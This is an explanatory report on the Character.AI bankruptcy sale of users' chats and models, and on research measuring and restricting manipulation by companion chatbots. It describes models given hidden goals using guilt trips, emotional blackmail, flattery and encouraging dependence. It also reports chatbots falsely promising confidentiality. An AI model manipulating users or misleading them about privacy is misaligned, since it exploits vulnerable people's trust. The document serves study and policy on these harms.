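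The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The US Trustee's filing reports 12 million monthly active users worldwide. At least 9 million US accounts must therefore be inactive, and their owners may never hear that their old chats are being sold.

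The company's records also link each chat to a user profile and IP address, and contain risk scores for users it had flagged. If the scores reflect distress or thoughts of self-harm, they could help a crisis service decide whom to contact or a fraudster decide whom to target.

### How bankruptcy law treats personal data

American law on this subject goes back to Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information with anyone. When it failed in 2000, it put its customer list, which included children's names and birthdays, up for sale. The FTC sued, then agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a company in a related business that bought the whole website and took over Toysmart's privacy promises. Dozens of states objected that even this would break the original promise. No such buyer came forward, and in 2001 a subsidiary of Disney,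 which owned most of Toysmart, agreed to pay $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

Congress added a rule on such sales to section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. It applies if a company has told its customers that it will not transfer their personally identifiable information to outsiders, and that policy is in effect on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information in only two situations:

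- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The US Trustee has appointed an ombudsman, the court has considered the circumstances of the sale, and nobody has shown that it would break another law.

The ombudsman investigates and advises the judge, who makes the decision. The rule depends on what the company promised, so a company that promised nothing doesn't need to satisfy it. Congress wrote the rule with customer lists in mind. The Code's definition of personally identifiable information covers names, addresses, card numbers and other details that would help someone identify or contact a customer, but it doesn't mention anything like a trained model.

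The most relevant recent decision is *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, which the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri issued in June 2025. 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with about 13 million customers, wanted to sell its business for $305 million to TTAM, a non-profit headed by its co-founder. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected at first, mostly over privacy. The judge approved the sale, but several of his conclusions affect Character.AI.

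The judge in 23andMe's bankruptcy held that a bankrupt company generally has to obey the same laws on transferring data as any other. He rejected the company's argument that it could ignore state laws restricting a sale because its privacy policy allowed one. In a remark published in *AI Weekly*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the center's lawyer Calli Schroeder called bankruptcy a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The 23andMe decision suggests that this goes too far, at least for obligations that come from the law and not only from a company's own policy.

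The ombudsman, Neil Richards, recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before transferring their genetic data. As a fallback, he suggested letting the buyer take the data but not use it until the customer consented. The judge required neither, reasoning that the parties could instead have reorganised 23andMe under its new owner, which would have kept the data within the company and avoided state consent laws. Reorganising would have cost about $20 million more and dropped the extra privacy protections TTAM had offered.

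Any rule about transferring data has a serious weakness. Buying a company gives the buyer the same control over its users' conversations as buying the conversations themselves, without any data being transferred. Purpose limitation, as in the EU, would restrict how the new owner uses the data in either case.

### What Character.AI had promised

The US Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". Parts of it allow the company to disclose personal information, and it permits a transfer if the company is sold. But the states point out that Character.AI also told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Character.AI updated the policy on 1 July 2026, when it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had said about a sale and how it had told users about the changes.

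Its chatbots were much less ambiguous. When asked whether a conversation was private, one said it would share nothing without the user's permission and called itself "a safe, confidential space". In a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, a chatbot posing as a therapist told researchers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

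The Delaware judge, Brendan Shannon, doesn't have to follow the Missouri court's decision in the 23andMe case, but if he did, the chatbots' promises probably wouldn't count as a privacy policy under section 363. The ombudsman in that case wanted to consider every assurance the company had given about privacy over the years, but the judge looked only at the formal policy in force on the day of filing. On that approach, the July version of Character.AI's policy would apply, even though many users signed up under an earlier one. The Missouri judge acknowledged that this could tempt a company to rewrite its policy just before bankruptcy, but he thought the damage would be limited because state law would still apply.

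The chatbots' promises could still matter under state laws against deceptive business practices. Character.AI could argue that its characters are fictional and don't speak for the company. That defence is reasonable when a pirate character claims to own a ship, but a user who asks whether a conversation is private is asking about the real service. The promises of confidentiality may also have made users more candid, as people were with Zhan and colleagues' sympathetic chatbots, which made similar promises.

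### Who would get what

The company set out the result of the auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| Asset | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Brand, website, apps and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of under-18s and their associated data | Not to Smirks and Pangs |
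| Perpetual, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property, and certain legal claims | Disney, for $20 million |

Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If that deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. The company expects to complete both sales around 31 December.

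Excluding minors' accounts from the sale only partly meets one of the states' main demands. The figure of 2.1 million covers accounts whose owners declared that they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may count as an adult, and someone who joined at 15 and is now 18 could have an adult account containing chats from when they were a minor. The attorneys general asked the court to protect chats that users "created when they were minors" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). In its announcement, the company refers instead to the accounts of under-18 users and doesn't say what will happen to the data excluded from the sale.

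Adults' sensitive conversations would move to the new owner. If Owen had used Character.AI, the sale would include what he wrote about his chest pains, his father's death and his daughter, who would have no account of her own to delete.

The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says Smirks and Pangs will continue to run the platform, and that user information is moving only so people can keep their accounts, characters and chats. This argument has some merit. Destroying the records, as happened with Toysmart's list, would protect users' privacy but take away companions that some of them rely on. Selling a working service to a new operator is also closer to what the FTC accepted in the Toysmart settlement than to selling a list of names.

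However, that settlement also required the buyer to take over the old privacy promises. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed as opening bidder had no such commitment. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances in the contract about privacy and users' consent would expire once the sale closed. The contract also required a court order transferring users' data without anyone's further consent. Some terms, including the price, improved at the auction, so others may have changed too. Character.AI now says the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy and safety standards, but users could rely on that commitment far more if the judge wrote it into the sale order.

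How far the old policy would bind the buyer without such an order is disputed. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that the buyer would inherit the policy but could change its practices with users' consent, perhaps by offering them something in return. The attorneys general argued that under the opening contract the buyer would not have to follow the policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

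The parties could settle much of this by adapting the ombudsman's second suggestion in the 23andMe case. Smirks and Pangs could take over the chats but keep each user's sealed until that user logged in and agreed to the new owner's terms. This would suit a companion service better than a genetic-testing company, because active users open the app often. The chats of people who never returned would stay sealed, and the buyer could delete them after a year with little effect on the service, since a chatbot can run without the histories of people who have left.

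Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret because publishing it might reveal the backer's investment strategy. The judge would approve the opening bid only if the name was disclosed. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Octave's venture fund owns Smirks and Pangs outright. Since Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's staff, the new owner may have to run the service with largely new people. TTAM, by contrast, offered jobs to all of 23andMe's employees.

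None of these accounts reports an allegation that Octave or Smirks and Pangs plans to use the conversations for political manipulation, fraud or any other covert campaign. The states' objections concern privacy, resale, children and the safety of the chatbots. The Consumer Federation of America came closest to raising concerns about influence when it warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

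It might take little money to obtain such material. The winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million American accounts not registered to minors, and it also pays for the app, the brand and the models. A government or a large criminal group could easily afford that. It would have had more trouble with the judge's insistence on knowing who was behind the bid, although front companies can also have front investors. Bankrupt companies' records are also openly sought as training data. According to Smalley, Google has offered $10 million for employee data from the defunct Spirit Airlines to train models.

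### Models trained on the excluded conversations

Removing minors' accounts from the sale would keep their chat logs from the buyer, but it would not change the models. According to Jones, Character.AI's training disclosure states that the company trains its models on people's interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that the training data included what children confided. If so, Smirks and Pangs could receive models trained on conversations it isn't allowed to obtain. The company's announcement lists the models among the assets for sale but doesn't address this issue.

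The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them, and cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models. The effect would depend on how the judge defined the categories. Excluding models trained on children's chats might affect only some of the models, but if the exclusion also covered adults' health or sexual disclosures, it could apply to almost every model that Character.AI had trained on its users' conversations.

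The company may be able to identify the affected models. According to the states' filings, it told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to that data. The ombudsman could ask to see these records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the court told the ombudsman to review any sale involving "AI-related assets" as well as personal data. That review would cover more than the customer information that section 363 was meant to protect.

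The court would then have several options for any model trained on minors' chats:

| Option | What the buyer would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the model as it is | Everything it learned from those chats | The exclusion would protect only the logs |
| Withhold the model | The app, but not that model | The buyer would need a replacement, and users might find their companions changed |
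| Retrain from a version that predates the chats | A model without their influence | It takes time and money, and depends on complete records and a saved earlier version |
| Sell the model for companionship only | Everything it learned, with limits on its use | Someone would have to check how the buyer used it |

Withholding a model need not shut the service down, because the buyer could run the characters on an open model fine-tuned on the conversations of adults who agreed. Creditors would object if the buyer paid less as a result. The fourth option resembles Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to apply purpose limitation to models. Bankruptcy is an unusually practical place to try it, because a judge already has to approve the transfer and can attach conditions.

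How much this matters depends on what the models learned. They may have memorised some passages word for word, which would give the buyer fragments of the excluded chats. Jones gives this as a reason to pause the sale. They may also have learned general tendencies, such as how to keep a lonely teenager talking. There is little evidence for either possibility in this case. Nobody has published a test of Character.AI's models for memorised chats or persuasive ability, and the company's disclosure leaves open whether it trained them to prolong conversations, as Chai did, or for some other result.

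Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, so its newest training data should contain fewer children's conversations. But the company may have built its newer models on older ones trained before the change.

The sale order also can't restrict every copy of the technology. Google isn't a buyer in this sale. Its licence dates from 2024, before any of these objections, and it is unclear whether what it received was trained on users' conversations. Judge Shannon can still set conditions on what Disney and Smirks and Pangs receive. But Disney's licence would be perpetual, and if it covers models, a second large company could keep using them whatever happened to the app.

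## How persuasive and manipulative ability is measured

Researchers measure both a companion model's efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do, and its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques.

A model can have a high propensity to manipulate but a low success rate, or the reverse. A companion might try to make a user feel guilty in every message, but he might soon learn to ignore it. Another might manipulate him only once, on the night he was deciding whether to cancel a doctor's appointment, and succeed.

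Propensity is much cheaper to test than efficacy, because a program can count manipulative techniques in transcripts, while testing efficacy takes real people and a comparison group. The best evidence so far suggests that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy, so developers probably can't rely on the cheaper test alone before releasing a model.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The tests covered three domains:

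- In public policy, people considered a national issue. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus, which was $3 for Americans.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their choice.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer risks. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

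The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

About a third of the people in each domain read a set of information cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. In the "explicit steering" condition, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

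The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures how much more effect a conversation had than slanted reading material. It probably understates the model's total effect.

People rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a view as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, and as reversed if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The bracketed figures in the table are odds ratios compared with the cards, where 1 means no difference.

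| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
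| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini had by far the largest effect in finance. It affected people's actions less than their beliefs. It significantly increased petition signing and bonus staking, but none of the other four actions.

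In health, Gemini barely outperformed the cards, and when it was given only a hidden goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. This doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, were more persuasive than the cards in the other domains. People also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it was given.

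The results also varied by country. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on policy and health, though fewer of them had strengthened their views. These comparisons used the overall rates at which people changed their minds or acted, so they don't show whether the AI was more effective in one country than in another.

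To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies about policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering, which told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet Gemini changed almost the same share of people's minds under both kinds of steering, and explicit steering won no more donations. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving a model a list of manipulation tactics added little to the effect of giving it a hidden goal.

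The finding is less certain outside policy conversations. Explicit steering strengthened more preferences in finance and reversed more in health, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to come to agree with Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These correlations are exploratory, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt with people who were already resisting.

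Counting tactics is also partly subjective. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts agreed with the judging model only slightly more often than chance, and they agreed with untrained people no more often than chance.

### Simulated users

A developer can test thousands of conversations overnight if a second language model plays the user. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios, a fifth of them about emotional support, and ran 13 models through four-turn conversations in each. GPT-4o played a user with a specified personality and weaknesses, and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

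Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, clearly more than the other nine models. These four are among the most capable models tested, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower. In the emotional-support scenarios, the most common strategies included flattery and encouraging dependence.

The benchmark also rates how well the simulated user resists. Models with higher manipulation scores met less resistance (a correlation of −0.89), and emotional blackmail was most closely linked to the user giving in. But in Google DeepMind's study, more manipulation brought little extra success, and appeals to guilt were associated with less change. GPT-4o, which played the user, may be easier to guilt-trip than a person. It also judged both the manipulation and the resistance, so rating a conversation as manipulative may have led it to rate the user's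 resistance lower.

Simulated users can change a model's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the share of replies containing manipulative tactics rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. They attribute the increase to differences in how real and simulated people talk.

A benchmark like CogManip is more useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, under identical conditions. Yue and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue aims such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, and its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence rose. Telling it to respect the user's autonomy lowered both by more than a point. The same instructions had almost no effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. A companion company could run this test on its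 model before and after training on conversation logs. A rise in the score would be concerning, though only a test with people could show whether the model had become more effective.

### Audits of ordinary conversations

A companion usually has no instructions to change anyone's mind, so what a model does unprompted also matters. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. Another model checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

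One study found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from models that had no instructions to persuade. Of 372 popular human answers to the same posts, 63% used at least one. The models' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 69% of their replies. In conversations about mental health, their most common technique was encouragement, which appeared in 53%.

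A test that nearly every reply fails is a poor measure of risk. Its list of techniques includes logic, evidence and encouragement, which most people want from an adviser. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a message can use a technique without persuading anyone.

The kinds of technique a model uses are more informative than the total. When the researchers told the models to persuade, the share of replies that invited the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. A similar fall after a company retrains its companion could be an early sign that the model has begun pushing people towards conclusions.

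Narrower audits, such as De Freitas and colleagues' test of how apps respond when users say goodbye, show clearer differences between apps. A useful audit of companions would also cover other moments, such as when a user mentions a new friend, wants to cancel a subscription or is thinking of seeing a therapist.

### Predicting belief change

Researchers could also try to estimate how well persuasion worked from the transcript alone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In most versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be beneficial or harmful, such as making people depend on it. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

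The researchers applied nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion, and compared the results with how much people's beliefs had changed. Eight had no significant relationship with belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with belief change at 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Asking a model directly how much the person's rating would change worked better. Four models read each transcript and the person's initial rating, then predicted the final one. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Giving the models the person's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

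These correlations make the predictions look better than they are. People's changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would typically be off by about 22 points. The models' predictions were typically off by 20 to 22 points.

Averaging predictions over thousands of conversations would cancel out much of this error, but not a consistent bias. GPT-4o underestimated the change by about 1.3 points, and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by about 2.8. A constant bias would not affect a comparison between two companion models. But Llama overestimated the change more when the chatbot's aim was harmful, so it could make one companion look more persuasive than another when the two were equally effective. For now, Shen and colleagues' method is best suited to choosing which models or conversations to test on people.

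### How developers and regulators use these tests

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in version 3.1 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The company would then need to document a safety case before releasing the model.

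Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". The definition includes no number, so it is a matter of judgement whether tripling the odds that someone reverses an investment decision would count as a substantial change. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model's weights, partly because it expects manipulation to do harm slowly and society to be able to defend itself. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that the company uses the study's methods to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The company has also released the materials so others can repeat the tests.

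OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, a beta version from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, dropped persuasion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five criteria a risk now has to meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A companion's influence over months would be unlikely to meet the last criterion, however harmful it was.

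OpenAI relies on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and looks for violations after release, according to I-COM's *OpenAI*. This could catch a campaign that used ChatGPT to write propaganda, but it would be much less likely to catch a companion that talks a lonely user out of seeing a doctor, because that wouldn't break the rules on political use.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its safety framework in August 2026, after an upcoming model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. It is unclear whether the revision will restore persuasion to the framework. Other developers do assess persuasion. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a section on harmful manipulation.

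These policies mainly cover the companies' own new models, but a companion service may fine-tune an existing model on its users' conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that version 2 of the company's framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). If intimate conversations do make a model more persuasive, it would probably happen during fine-tuning, and a test of the original model would miss it.

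Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models in 2025. Akbulut and colleagues explain that both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome.

Under such a definition, a regulator needs evidence that a model's manipulation works, and counting its guilt trips would not be enough. But no ethical experiment can set out to cause significant harm. Participants in Google DeepMind's study could lose at most a few dollars, so a regulator would have to judge from small, harmless losses whether a model is likely to cause serious ones.

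### How many people a test of companion data would need

A comparison between copies of one model trained with and without intimate conversations is missing. It would need many participants because any difference is probably small and opinions vary widely.

The number needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *d*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's final ratings and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 1 percentage point, *n* is about 9,800.

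Asking people for their opinion beforehand reduces the required sample size, *n*, because much of the variation in final ratings was there from the start. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of *r*, researchers can multiply *n* by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.8 cuts *n* from 9,800 to about 3,500.

A correlation of 0.8 may be too optimistic for personal advice. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it implies that people's changes would have a standard deviation of only about 16 points, but Shen and colleagues observed 22. Their figure implies a correlation of about 0.61 and a group size of about 6,100.

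| Difference to detect | No adjustment | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 pp, the gain from Hackenburg's reward model | 1,900 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 1 pp | 9,800 | 3,500 | 6,100 |
| 0.5 pp, about the effect of personalisation in politics | 39,200 | 14,100 | 24,500 |

An experiment with three copies of a model would therefore need between 10,500 and 18,400 people to detect a difference of one point. That is more than Google DeepMind recruited but far fewer than the 76,977 people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a large company or a government institute could afford it.

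A model's effect on people's actions is harder to measure than its effect on their opinions. If 20% of people made a doctor's appointment after talking to one model and 21% did after talking to another, researchers would need about 25,600 people in each group to detect the difference. Knowing people's opinions beforehand would probably reduce that number much less than it does in studies of opinion change.

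Recruiting more people also can't remove the variation that comes from training, since two copies of a model trained on the same conversations in a different order will differ slightly. If such copies varied in persuasiveness by half a point (an invented figure), comparing one copy trained on intimate conversations with one trained on ordinary conversations would carry an uncertainty of about 0.7 points, however many people took part. Training five copies on each set of conversations would reduce this to about 0.3 points, and researchers could divide the same participants among the copies.

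### What short tests with strangers miss

Even a large experiment of this kind would cover only one conversation with a stranger. It would leave out any closeness or reliance that builds up over weeks, and what the model could do with the things Owen had confided over months.

If a model moved 2% of users by 30 points and had no effect on the rest, the average change would be 0.6 points. An experiment designed to detect a one-point difference would probably miss this. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that an effect concentrated in a few users is worth testing for. Researchers could recruit enough lonely or recently bereaved people to analyse them separately, but an ethics committee would be most reluctant to expose these people to a manipulative chatbot.

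Most efficacy tests also give the model a position to argue for and measure how far people move towards it. A companion trained to prolong conversations has no such position. It might influence Owen mainly by keeping things as they are, so that he goes on putting off the doctor, sees fewer friends and keeps his subscription. A before-and-after rating would record no change. Researchers would have to follow people for months to detect this influence, and compare them with similar people who used a different companion or none.

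Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. According to King, Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test manipulation involving deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and images. Voice may matter particularly for companions, since a pause or a hurt tone can pressure someone without leaving anything in the transcript that a program could count.

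## How the ability could be restricted

A companion company can store less of what users confide, keep it out of training, train the model for a different result, try to remove what the model has learned, or limit what the finished model does. Governments can order a company to destroy a model or ban some of its uses. The table shows which of the three places of insight each measure affects.

| Measure | Conversation logs | User profile | Model weights |
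|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less, deleting sooner | Yes | Yes | Only if deletion comes before training |
| Filtering before training | No | No | Partly |
| Changing the training target | No | No | Yes, but later training can reverse it |
| Removing an ability from the weights | No | No | Partly, and often reversibly |
| Limits after release | No | How the company uses it | Only on the company's own servers |
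| Deletion order | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone can trace the affected models |
| Ban on manipulation | No | Some uses | Some uses |

### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Owen's service could keep his messages on his own phone, delete them after 30 days, or save only a short profile that he can edit. Thieves, buyers and governments could then get less of his data from the service. If Character.AI had deleted chats after a year without a login, many conversations from its millions of inactive accounts would probably not be for sale.

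Limiting what a companion stores would have some drawbacks for users. A companion that forgot every month that Owen's father was dead would hurt him, and a service that kept no history couldn't detect that his mood had been sinking since spring. But in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, so a service could probably store much less without losing what draws people to it.

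Deleting conversations early keeps them out of a model's weights only if the deletion happens before training. A company that trains on new conversations weekly will have used Owen's messages before a 30-day limit expires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests in its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first. If the wait were longer than the storage period, the company could train only on conversations that users had chosen to keep.

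### Filtering conversations before training

A filter is usually another model that reads each conversation and drops those that fit a description. A company could drop conversations about certain topics, such as suicide or sex, or those in which the chatbot behaved manipulatively.

Filtering training data has worked well for dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on the subject from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also strongly resisted relearning the material, even when fine-tuned on 300 million word fragments of relevant text.

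Text about how people respond to fear, guilt and flattery fills novels and advice columns, so it is harder to filter out of training data than text about making a pathogen more dangerous, which is rare, has a distinctive vocabulary and is of no use to most people. A company that dropped every intimate conversation from its fine-tuning data would still have a model pre-trained on a great deal of text about abandonment.

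O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were processing. A user profile adds information to that text, so the model would still have notes on Owen's fears, whatever the company had left out of its training data.

A topic filter would also miss many intimate conversations. If a service had two million of them and the filter caught 95% (both figures are invented), the 100,000 it missed would still outnumber the conversations used to train Hackenburg's reward model.

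Filtering by conduct tends to catch only crude cases. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, it sometimes left subtler manipulation in place. Chang and colleagues removed deliberately deceptive arguments from their training data, but their model still became more likely to argue for conspiracy theories.

A more effective topic filter also makes the model less helpful, because it removes more of the conversations from which the model could best learn to recognise a crisis.

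### Changing what the training rewards

A company can instead keep the conversations and stop rewarding replies that exploit them. A simple way is to subtract a penalty from the reward model's score:

*S* = *p* − *λm*

Here *p* is the predicted chance that Owen keeps talking, *m* is another model's estimate of the chance that the reply is manipulative, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the results for the four draft replies to Owen's message that he should get some sleep, again with invented scores.

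| Draft reply | *p* | *m* | Score if *λ* = 1 | Score if *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes him good night | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Urges him to ring the doctor | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Suggests talking about his daughter tomorrow | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Begs him not to go | 0.58 | 0.90 | −0.32 | −1.22 |

Without a penalty, the app sends Owen a message begging him to stay. With a moderate penalty, it switches to the offer to talk about his daughter, which uses the same fear more gently. Only with the larger penalty does it simply say good night. The reply about the doctor is never chosen, because nothing in the formula rewards Owen's health. The company could add a reward for users who get medical help, but it would then be training the model to persuade, though for a better purpose.

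There is some evidence that training can separate a model's general ability from its tendency to manipulate. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training or objectives may explain why GPT-5.4 scored lower for manipulation than similarly capable models in their *CogManip* benchmark. They also found that none of the 13 models ever flatly denied facts, probably because ordinary safety training penalises this heavily. The models more often confused the issue or made users doubt their own point of view. Penalties may therefore lead models to use forms of manipulation that are harder to detect, as in the invented example.

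The company would probably lose some engagement, though Chai's results suggest the loss could be modest, since the reward model that only prolonged conversations did the least to bring people back. A new target also leaves the old logs in place, and a later owner could use them to train the model for engagement again.

### Removing an ability from the weights

According to the EDPB's *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (2025), a person's right to erasure requires the company to delete their data from the training set and remove its influence on the model. Because retraining without the data is expensive, researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, which train the finished model a little further to remove something it has learned.

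In a common version, the developer chooses examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

*K* − *αF*

where *K* is the model's average error on the text to keep, *F* is its average error on the text to forget, and *α* sets how hard to push. The model gets worse at the second kind of text while training tries to hold the first steady.

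Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, reversed leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning. A more durable method is to train a fresh or partly scrambled model on the replies of a model that has undergone unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the second model picks up the first one's behaviour but not its hidden knowledge. In tests on simple language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version of their method was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60 to 80% as much computing power.

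These methods suit knowledge that a developer can separate from everything else. A model can forget how to culture a pathogen and still explain how vaccines work. But the comforting reply "You haven't been forgotten" and the guilt trip "Everyone leaves, and now you're doing it to me" both depend on recognising what Owen is afraid of. If the developer puts the guilt trip in the forget set and the comforting reply in the keep set, a change that makes the model worse at recognising the fear raises both *F* and *K*. Training can still teach the model not to write guilt trips, but the model keeps the insight it would need to write them.

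No study found so far has tried to make a model unlearn its manipulative ability while preserving its ability to comfort. A fair test would measure both abilities with human participants, then check how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the manipulative ability.

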